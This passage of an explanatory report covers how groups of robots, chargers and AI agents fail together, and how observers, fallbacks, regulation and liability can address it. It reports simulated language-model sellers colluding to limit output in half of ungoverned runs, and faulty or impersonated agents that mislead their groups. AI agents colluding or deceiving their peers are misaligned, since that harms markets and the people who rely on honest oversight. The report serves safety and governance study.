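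The engineer must also choose F correctly. If F is too small, faulty devices can still mislead the group, and if it is too large, the devices discard so much information that they may never agree. An attacker can push the number of faulty robots above F by making one radio appear to be several robots. In a simulation reported in *Crowd Vetting* (2020), a network that could tolerate one faulty robot failed when two invented robots joined it. When the real robots also ran a program to detect invented ones, they rejected the invented robots' influence.

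### Faulty language models and faulty robots

Groups of language models are sensitive to faulty members too. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026) tested groups of 4, 8 and 16 agents that had to settle on one number and had no reason to prefer any of them. The agents ran on Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. Agreement collapsed when a single agent was faulty. With no faulty agents, larger groups agreed less often than smaller ones, and mentioning in the prompt that faulty agents might be present also made agreement less likely.

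Discarding extremes helps here. In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026), 15 honest agents exchanged proposals with a growing number of faulty ones. Agreement became less common as faulty agents joined, and sometimes failed even where it was theoretically achievable. With the rule of discarding extremes added, the honest agents agreed in nearly 100% of trials.

That result comes from favourable conditions and only 30 trials per setting. Even 30 successes out of 30 would be compatible with a failure rate of almost 10%. The faulty agents pushed towards extreme values, which the rule removes, and they did not know that the honest agents used the rule. A more careful opponent could stay just inside the honest range.

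Sentences are harder to filter than numbers because they have no largest or smallest values to discard. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) therefore has each agent rate the answers it receives, discard the weak ones and revise its own answer. The agents do not rely on the confidence that senders report, since a faulty sender could claim to be certain. But if all the agents run the same model, they may all overrate the same wrong answer.

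A group can expel faulty members instead of ignoring them. *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO* (2026) describes a swarm that new robots can join and whose members control access through a shared digital ledger. The researchers tested it with real robots, starting with eight in an arena of one square metre and adding more until 24 were active. The robots checked for faulty members every two and a half minutes, so a faulty robot could mislead the others for that long between checks. Because batteries and robots were limited, the experiment continued for at most 15 minutes after the swarm reached that size, which is too short to show how well the method would work over a whole day.

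### An observer for the whole group

Filters and resilient consensus work on single commands and values, so neither would detect that all the chargers on a street have drifted into charging in the same half-hour. The German organic computing programme added an observer and a controller to detect and correct such collective behaviour. As *Comparison of Self-Aware and Organic Computing Systems* (2018) explains, the observer turns data from the devices into a description of the current situation, and the controller uses it to decide what to do. The controller can also change what the observer looks for. The devices continue to organise themselves, and the controller intervenes only if the situation conflicts with the goals people have set.

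Researchers in organic computing have measured emerging order as a drop in Shannon's entropy:

M = H(before) − H(now).

Spreading the eight chargers evenly over four half-hour slots again gives an H of 2 bits. If five move into one slot and one remains in each of the others, H falls to 1.55 and M is 0.45. If all eight choose the same slot, M is 2. An observer can calculate M separately for start times, positions or speeds to see which kind of order is forming.

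Order can be useful, as with coordinated traffic signals, so someone must decide which patterns should raise an alarm. The alarm threshold must also allow for chance, because eight chargers that each pick one of four slots at random will be spread evenly only about 4% of the time.

IBM's autonomic computing programme used a similar loop with four steps: monitor, analyse, plan and execute. The observer covers the first two and the controller the other two. The main difference is that an autonomic loop typically keeps one resource, such as a server, within a desired range, while the organic observer monitors a population that already organises itself. IBM expected a large system to contain hundreds or thousands of autonomic loops. Without an observer, these could interfere with one another, as the chargers with the shared meter did.

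In *Architectures for Robust Self-Organizing Energy Systems under Information and Control Constraints*, Frost and Nieße (2026) tested the idea on software agents for a neighbourhood's wind turbines, solar panels, batteries and households. The agents exchanged messages to use as much locally produced power as possible. At step 20, one agent began sending false power values, and the group's solutions fell outside their normal range. From step 36, a controller excluded that agent, and the solutions returned to normal.

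Frost and Nieße compared a central controller, which informed every agent directly, with local controllers that each warned only their neighbours, which passed the warning on. Both restored the quality of the solutions, but the local controllers sometimes caused more messages than the system ever needed in normal operation. If one of 50 agents is excluded and each agent has four neighbours, a central controller sends 49 messages, while the remaining agents may send nearly 200 if each one warns all its neighbours. A central controller can also give the excluded agent's work to another agent. A local controller often has too little information about the other agents to do this, so a solar panel might be left without an agent to manage it.

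The observer had to read the contents of messages. In earlier work by the same researchers, no version could reliably detect false values from the timing and volume of messages alone. Observers that each watched a single agent did best, and they also help protect privacy because households don't have to send their data to a central office. Frost and Nieße suggest combining local observers that read messages with a central one that monitors only traffic patterns, but they have not measured how a controller at both levels performs. Their tests involved no physical devices, and the excluded agent was faulty. A false fault report that spreads from neighbour to neighbour could cut off a healthy device just as efficiently.

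### Fallbacks and rate limits

When a device loses its connection or detects a fault, it needs a fallback, a simpler behaviour that it can carry out alone. A charger that loses contact with the shared meter might drop to 3.5 kilowatts, so that eight chargers together stay within the cable's 28-kilowatt limit. The right fallback depends on how many devices may need it at once. Feng and colleagues suggest testing fallbacks by causing faults on purpose and recording how often the fallback succeeds and how long it takes. Tests of a fleet should disconnect many devices together, because a test in which one robotaxi calls for help would not reproduce a queue like the one that formed in San Francisco.

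*3D Guard-Layer* (Kurshan, Xie and Franzon, 2025) proposes building the fallback into the hardware, as a second layer of circuits stacked on a device's main AI chip. This layer would run its own "shadow" models, some of them using spare sensors, and compare their results with the main model's. It would also watch for unusual heat or activity in the chip. If it detected an attack, it would replace the main model with a shadow model without waiting for the cloud.

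The design could shorten the response to an attack, but unlike a simple safety filter, the guard is itself a set of learned models, which an engineer would have to test as carefully as the main one. A plain circuit that limits a charger to 3.5 kilowatts does far less, but an engineer can verify it completely. If every car in a fleet had the same guard, a false alarm caused by unusual weather could switch them all to the backup at once. A guard inside one device also can't detect a harmful pattern that appears only across the group.

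Rate limits slow down harmful patterns even when no one has identified them. For example, when the five chargers each correct half the gap, their swings grow by half every minute. If no charger may change its power by more than 0.5 kilowatts a minute, the swings stop growing, and the load alternates indefinitely between about 1.1 kilowatts of spare capacity and 1.4 kilowatts of excess. The rule is still unstable, but the swings stay too small to blow the fuse.

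The same limit also slows useful reactions. If someone switches on an 8-kilowatt heater when the cable is already full, the chargers need more than three minutes to make room for it. Engineers can reduce this problem by letting devices cut their power immediately but raise it only slowly. Random delays spread out when devices react but don't limit how much they change their power.

### When stopping is dangerous

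Stopping is usually the safest fallback for a single robot on an empty floor. But stopping can be dangerous if the device is in the wrong place, if other things depend on it, or if many devices stop together.

| Device | Danger of stopping at once | A safer fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi on an elevated highway | Other vehicles hit it or get stuck behind it | Drive slowly to the next safe place, using its own sensors |
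| Drone in a crowded sky | It falls | Land in a place and at a time reserved for it |
| Robot in a doorway | It blocks the way out | Clear the doorway, then stop |
| Solar inverter | The grid loses too much power | Reduce output gradually |

A robotaxi can use the fallback in the first row only if it can still drive safely without the cloud. If its sensors have failed, it may have to stop anyway, and the operator then needs another way to protect the passengers. A single stop command for a whole fleet is therefore rarely enough. In an orderly shutdown, cars near a parking place might leave the road first while the others keep moving. Devices also need to restart in sequence, because resuming all together can recreate the problem that led to the shutdown.

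A stop command can also get lost. If each of 1,000 devices has a 99% chance of receiving it, ten of them miss it on average, and the chance that all of them receive it is about 0.004%. Repeating the command helps with random losses but not with a device that has lost its connection. The alternative is to give each device a permission to work that expires after, say, ten minutes unless it receives a new one. A device that loses its connection then switches to its fallback when its permission expires, without a command.

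Permissions that expire make a dangerous group much more likely to stop, but they also make a healthy group stop when the network fails, which is apparently what happened to the Apollo Go cars in Wuhan. Longer permissions let devices keep working through more of the short network failures, but they also let a disconnected device go on doing harm for longer. Ten minutes might be reasonable for a charger but far too long for a car that has started running red lights.

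### Whether a central observer brings back the weak point

One reason to spread decisions over many devices is to prevent any single failure from stopping them all. A central observer becomes a single point of failure if the devices cannot work without it. If that observer is available 99.9% of the time, the whole fleet stops for almost nine hours a year.

If the devices continue under their own rules, the observer's absence matters only when a harmful pattern develops while the observer is offline. A pattern that appears at a random time has a one in 1,000 chance of doing so. But the outage and the pattern may have a common cause. A blackout could shut down the observer and the traffic signals together, leaving the group unsupervised when it most needed supervision.

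A wrong command is more dangerous than a missing one because it can reach every device within seconds. Engineers can limit the damage by letting the observer tighten limits but never loosen them. For example, the observer could reduce a charger's power below 3.5 kilowatts, while a circuit in the charger prevents anything higher. An attacker who took over the observer could then stop the street's cars from charging, but could not overload the cable.

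That protection works only where less activity is always safer. A command that reduces a charger's power is almost harmless, but one that slows every car on a motorway or cuts the output of every solar panel can cause the accident it was meant to prevent. For such devices, the limits on the observer have to cover reductions as well as increases, for instance by capping how much it can change in a minute and how many devices it can change at once. A second observer with its own power supply and network can check the first one's commands, but if both run the same software, they will probably make the same mistakes.

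## Rules and responsibility for collectives of devices

If a monitoring system can slow every car on a street, someone must own it and be responsible for its mistakes. An operator can do both for its own fleet, but no company controls all the machines on a public street. When products from different makers cause harm together, each maker can usually change only its own product and may lack the data to work out what happened.

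### Three tiers of common control

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report prepared by the Gradient Institute for the Australian government, sorts groups of AI agents into tiers by how much governance their owners share. In the first tier, singular governance, one organisation controls every agent. In federated governance, several organisations each control their own agents but accept common rules. An open environment has no central authority, and common standards are voluntary. The weakest governance shared by any two interacting agents determines the group's tier.

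Reid and colleagues consider only language-model agents. They write that their framework may fit other kinds of AI but do not claim that it does, so applying it to devices is an extension. The tiers transfer fairly easily because they depend on who can change an agent, not on how the agent works. The controls are harder to transfer because many rely on structured messages and logs, while cars and chargers often affect one another through a road or a cable.

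A robotaxi fleet seems to fall under singular governance, because Waymo could rewrite its confirmation rule, hire more helpers or suspend its service without asking any other company. But Reid and colleagues warn that an organisation may wrongly place a system in this tier if it overlooks an agent that a customer or supplier controls. Similarly, once two robotaxi companies share a junction, neither can command the other's cars, and both fleets belong to a larger group with much weaker common rules.

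A hospital ward is closer to federated governance. Suppose a pump gives a patient a painkiller that slows breathing, and the pump stops if the patient's blood oxygen falls too low. Another maker's device supplies oxygen and increases the flow whenever blood oxygen falls. The extra oxygen can keep the level normal while the patient breathes less and less, so the pump doesn't stop. Neither maker can change the other's device, but the hospital can refuse to use the two together unless the pump also measures breathing. Its purchase contracts can also require synchronised clocks and shared logs, so that an investigator can work out the order of events.

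Household devices on a public grid fit the tiers less neatly. Their makers and owners have no joint contract, and Reid and colleagues don't directly analyse cases where consumers' agents interact with one another. But grid connection rules and product rules, such as Britain's random delay, bind many of them. The group is therefore roughly federated in its start times but open in its learned behaviour. If thousands of chargers learn to favour the same hour, the network operator can measure the resulting peak in demand but can't inspect or change the software that causes it.

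### California after the blackout

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, adopted new rules on 28 April 2026. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies must respond to calls from emergency services within 30 seconds. During the San Francisco blackout, one call to Waymo lasted 53 minutes. Local emergency officials can also close an area to driverless cars by electronic message, and companies then have two minutes to direct their fleets to leave or avoid it. When public safety requires it, the DMV can limit a company's fleet size, or where, how fast and in what weather its cars drive.

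The California DMV's *Autonomous vehicle milestones* shows that the agency released a draft of these rules in April 2025 and a revision on 3 December 2025, 17 days before the blackout. The blackout therefore did not prompt the rules, although it may have influenced the final version. State senator Dave Cortese said the rules might not change companies' operations much in the short term, according to CBS News' *Driverless cars in California can now get traffic tickets*.

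California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a company that wants to run a commercial service to describe its safety case and report which vehicles became immobilised in the previous 12 months. For ordinary cars, the company must also drive at least 50,000 test miles at each stage of testing. Fifty cars that each drive 100 miles a day would finish a stage in ten days without showing how 800 cars share a pool of helpers. The DMV could ask about this because the safety case has to cover operational safety.

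Senate Bill 1246, which Cortese wrote and the governor signed on 30 September 2026, deals with whole fleets more directly. It takes effect on 1 July 2028. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026) defines a fleetwide failure as one that originates in shared software, communications, navigation or operations, and that immobilises a "substantial number" of one manufacturer's vehicles in a local area or makes them unsafe to operate. If this could endanger traffic or delay emergency services, the manufacturer must immediately tell the affected cities where the vehicles are. It must also send technicians, where appropriate, to vehicles it can't recover remotely. Conklin (2026) notes in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities* that companies previously had no duty to help at the scene.

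The manufacturer must also have enough communications capacity for the largest number of simultaneous remote-help sessions it expects, which it estimates itself, and enough staff to respond immediately. CBS News reported that an earlier version of the bill limited how many vehicles one remote operator could monitor, but the signed law contains no such limit. The staffing duty has an exception for wider failures of the mobile network, which a blackout could well cause.

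A city can sue for up to $10,000 for each vehicle that obstructs emergency work for more than 30 minutes after an official requests a technician. Time that a dispatcher spends on hold before making the request may not count toward the 30 minutes. Even if all 63 cars that people may have had to retrieve during the blackout had met this condition, the penalty would have totaled at most $630,000. The law's new penalties do not cover a shortage of remote helpers. To enforce the duty to have enough helpers, the DMV has to refuse to renew a permit or approve driving in new conditions unless the manufacturer certifies that it complies.

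The definition of a fleetwide failure also covers only one manufacturer at a time. If cars from three companies block one another, each company might have too few stuck vehicles to meet the definition, even if the street is completely blocked.

A second agency, the California Public Utilities Commission, regulates robotaxis as a passenger service. In January 2026, it received Waymo's account of the blackout. The DMV's April rules leave the commission's requirements unchanged, according to Covington's *California's new AV rules open door to heavy-duty deployment* (2026). Under the new law, the DMV may share its records of fleet failures with the commission. The law's preamble states that neither agency has the job of balancing all the public interests that driverless cars affect.

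In November 2026, the California DMV showed that it can restrict a whole fleet at once when it banned Waymo's cars from state freeways as an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). It acted because cars had driven through construction zones, not because of a mass stoppage (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). Waymo then stopped using freeways throughout the United States (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). It had used them in five of its 13 operating areas. No regulator has a comparable power to restrict the mixture of household devices on a grid all at once.

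### Suspension in China

Chinese authorities responded to the Wuhan stoppage by freezing new permits, according to Alvarez, and Apollo Go stayed off the city's roads for about four months. A suspension like this prevents another stoppage while it lasts, but it does little to help other operators make their fleets safer unless someone publishes the cause.

### What EU law tests

Several European Union laws apply to AI inside products. They have different purposes and start dates, and none of them requires anyone to test an accidental collective.

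| Law | When it applies | What it examines |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, duties for high-risk AI | 2 December 2027 for listed uses, 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products | The product, with some attention to how it interacts with other systems |
| Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 | The machine, or several machines that someone combines into one |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting since 11 September 2026, most other duties from 11 December 2027 | The product's security, including its effects on other devices and networks |
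| Product Liability Directive | Products that makers place on the market after 9 December 2026 | A product that has already caused harm, including foreseeable effects of products used with it |

An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the AI Act's dates, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The Act's listed uses include AI that serves as a safety component in managing road traffic or the electricity supply. That could cover a network operator's control software, but probably not an ordinary home charger.

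AI counts as high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and certain EU laws already require an outside safety assessment of that product. Many medical devices meet this condition. Their makers must identify foreseeable risks, test the AI, and document how it interacts with other hardware and software. After the sale, they must monitor the AI and, where relevant, analyse how it interacts with other AI systems.

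The Act therefore covers interaction between devices, but each maker assesses it for its own product. The pump's maker would have to consider automatic oxygen supply if it could foresee that combination. The Act does not require anyone to test the ward as a whole. A separate EU law on medical devices is stricter about planned combinations. If a maker intends its device for use with other equipment, the whole combination must be safe. The AI Act's high-risk duties do not apply directly to cars, and the EU has to build them into its vehicle approval rules.

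The Machinery Regulation covers factory machines and many mobile robots, but not ordinary road vehicles. It requires an outside assessment of safety functions that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". It is less clear whether this includes a model that learns before the sale and then stays fixed. The maker must also consider any hazards from later changes in behaviour that it can foresee when it sells the machine. A delivery robot that learns to pass on the left might satisfy this requirement in every test with robots of the same model and still block another maker's robots.

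The regulation also treats several machines as one if somebody arranges and controls them to work as a whole towards a common end. A company that sells a coordinated swarm for a cloakroom would probably have to assess the swarm as one machine. Robots from five makers that happen to share a pavement would not meet the definition, though they might collide more often. The regulation does require that connecting another device to a machine not create a hazard, but the pavement robots can get in one another's way without being connected.

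The Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for most products that connect to a device or network, with exceptions including cars and medical devices. It requires products to minimise harm to the services of other devices and networks, which addresses attacks such as Mirai. Makers must also report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours.

The same law requires security updates, where appropriate, to install automatically unless the user opts out. This helps stop an infection from spreading, but it also spreads a faulty update faster. Makers can limit that danger by releasing updates in stages, but the devices that wait longest then stay exposed to attack. The security rules do not cover synchronised charging, which can overload a cable even when every charger is secure.

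### Harm with more than one cause

The Product Liability Directive lets an injured person claim compensation from the maker of a defective product without proving negligence. The new version covers software. When deciding whether a product is defective, a court must consider the product's ability to keep learning and the reasonably foreseeable effects of other products that people can be expected to use with it.

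In the house with the locked door, this could help a resident injured in the fire. The maker of the energy function could probably have foreseen that someone might plug a sensor into one of its sockets. The maker of the security function could have foreseen that a sensor might lose power, and should not have treated the missing signal as proof of an empty house. A court might find both products defective even though each met its specification.

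If two makers are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim the full amount from either. Suppose the damage is €100,000 and a court later assigns 70% of the responsibility to the first maker and 30% to the second. The injured person can collect €100,000 from the second maker, which can then try to recover €70,000 from the first. If the first is bankrupt, the second bears the whole cost. This rule protects the injured person, but a small maker could have to pay for a failure that was mostly another maker's fault.

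Liability is harder to establish when no product in the group is defective. If a court decides that neither maker could have foreseen the combination, the victim has no claim under the directive. The victim could still sue a hospital, an installer or an operator for negligence under national law. The European Commission proposed common rules for some negligence claims involving AI, but withdrew the proposal in 2025.

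Proof is another obstacle. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right. But a log from one device may not show what the others were doing. In the ward, the pump's log would show a normal oxygen level, and only the other device's log would show how much extra oxygen was needed to keep it there.

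Liability also works badly when many people each suffer a small harm. If stranded cars delay 10,000 people by half an hour each, the total loss is 5,000 hours, but hardly anyone has a reason to sue. The directive covers injury, property damage and data loss, but not lost time alone. For such harm, a rule that an agency can enforce before or during the failure is more useful than a claim afterwards.

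### Capacity for the worst hour

One proposal would require operators to prove, before adding devices, that the services those devices share can cope with bad conditions. Reid and colleagues suggest setting a maximum workload for each human reviewer. If requests exceeded it, the system would have to slow down, pause less important agents or bring in more reviewers. A robotaxi company would have to calculate how many helpers it needs in a blackout and recall cars before the queue of requests grows.

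In the earlier example, each car asked for help three times per hour of driving during a blackout, and each answer took a minute. A car that never had to wait would therefore spend one minute in every 21 with a helper. If cars ask independently, the number of helpers needed to avoid a queue about 99.8% of the time depends on the size of the fleet.

| Cars | Average number of cars with a helper | Helpers needed | Cars per helper |
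|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 38 | 56 | 14 |
| 50 | 2.4 | 7 | 7 |

The small company needs twice as many helpers per car, because chance variations are larger relative to a small fleet. On a normal day the larger company would have about seven cars asking for help at once, so most of its 56 helpers would have nothing urgent to do. A strict capacity rule therefore costs money every day to prevent a rare failure, and favours large companies. Small companies could share a pool of helpers, but a failure in the pool would strand all their fleets.

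Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* (2026) objected to an April version of the bill as rigid and prescriptive, and preferred rules based on performance. This is a good argument against fixed staffing ratios, since cars that rarely need help require fewer helpers. It is a weaker argument against limiting how long a car can wait for help, because the company could meet the limit by adding helpers, improving the software or running fewer cars. The regulator would still have to choose the emergency that the company must plan for, because a company choosing alone may pick one that its existing staff can handle.

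### Reports that cross company boundaries

Investigators can learn about dangerous interactions only if someone records them. According to Reid and colleagues, public databases mostly contain harms that have already become public, while companies keep subtler failures to themselves. SB 1246 should improve this for robotaxis by requiring manufacturers to send the DMV records every quarter and the agency to publish summary statistics for each manufacturer.

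Separate reports can hide a collective failure. Suppose three companies each have ten cars stuck at the same junction on the same evening. Each company reports ten stops, which may look like a minor problem. Only someone who combines the reports can see that 30 cars were blocking one junction, and only if the reports give exact times and places instead of quarterly totals.

Companies object that detailed records reveal their routes, weaknesses and business plans, and attackers could learn from them too. An independent body could hold the details and publish the findings. A partial model is the confidential system NASA has run since 1976, through which pilots and others in American aviation report safety problems. But those reports come mostly from people who noticed something wrong. Household devices would have to record problems automatically, and the makers of cheap devices would have to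 pay for clocks, storage and data protection.

### Knowing which device did what

Combined records are of limited use if investigators can't tell the devices apart. A device identity gives each machine a secret key and a certificate from an issuer that the others trust. The machine signs its messages with the key, and recipients can check the signature against the certificate. This would prevent one radio from posing as several robots, but it wouldn't stop a genuine robot with a broken sensor from sending false positions under its own name.

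Reid and colleagues hold that other controls depend on identity, and they list common standards for agent identity among the things still missing. They also argue that some party should be answerable for each agent, because an agent can't be punished like an employee. The record for a charger or a robot would therefore have to link its certificate to an owner, operator or maker.

The main objection to a permanent identity is that it lets others follow a device, and through it a person, around a city. Security systems for messages between cars reduce this problem by giving each car temporary certificates that it changes regularly. The issuer can usually still exclude a device by cancelling its certificates. This helps against a hijacked robot, but it is dangerous if a large manufacturer controls the issuer and can keep a rival's robots off the pavement.

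### Testing rivals together

Shared test sites would let makers try their products with other makers' devices. Makers of telecoms equipment and hospital software already hold events to check whether their products can exchange data. A site for collectives would also have to check how devices affect one another, including devices that exchange no data. Reid and colleagues recommend starting with few agents and limited actions, then adding complexity. They also recommend deliberately causing faults such as late replies and garbled messages.

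The main obstacle to joint testing is the number of combinations. If 20 makers each brought one product, there would be 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three to test, and any software update could make earlier results out of date. Test sites would have to concentrate on common or especially dangerous combinations. Large companies could send engineers to every event, while a small maker might manage one a year. If attendance became a condition of sale, the fees could keep small makers out of the market. A public reference device, such as a simulated robot that behaves badly in several known ways, would let them do some of the testing in-house.

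### Governing the rules of interaction

Another approach is to leave the devices' software unchanged and set rules for how they interact. *Institutional AI* (2026) develops this idea for language-model agents. A public document lists the states an agent may be in, what moves it between them, the penalties for a breach and how the agent can regain its position. A separate program looks for evidence of breaches, applies the penalties and keeps a log that nobody can alter undetected.

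Researchers tested public rules with automatic penalties in a simulated market where language-model sellers decided how much to produce and could profit by jointly limiting output. Severe collusion occurred in 50% of 90 runs without any governance and in 5.6% of 90 runs with the rules and penalties. A written ban in the agents' prompts did not reliably reduce collusion. This is good evidence that consequences can matter more than instructions in that market. But the penalty program had clean data on every seller, while a monitor on a real street has to work with faulty meters and missing messages.

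On the shared cable, such rules might let a charger use any spare power as long as it obeys the current limit. It would receive a warning after one breach and have to stay below 3.5 kilowatts for a day after a second. The chargers could come from any maker and run any software, as long as each could receive the limit and an independent switch could enforce it. A fine would work only if the owner or maker had to pay it, since a charger has no money.

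Whoever sets and enforces the rules has a lot of power. A charging company that also managed the cable could write limits that suit its own chargers, and a faulty meter could penalise devices that had followed the rules. Dividing the work would help. A public body could write the rules, the network operator could measure the load, and an independent body could hear complaints. A national grid can probably afford that arrangement. For eight chargers on one cable, a fixed limit of 3.5 kilowatts each wastes some capacity but costs far less to run.
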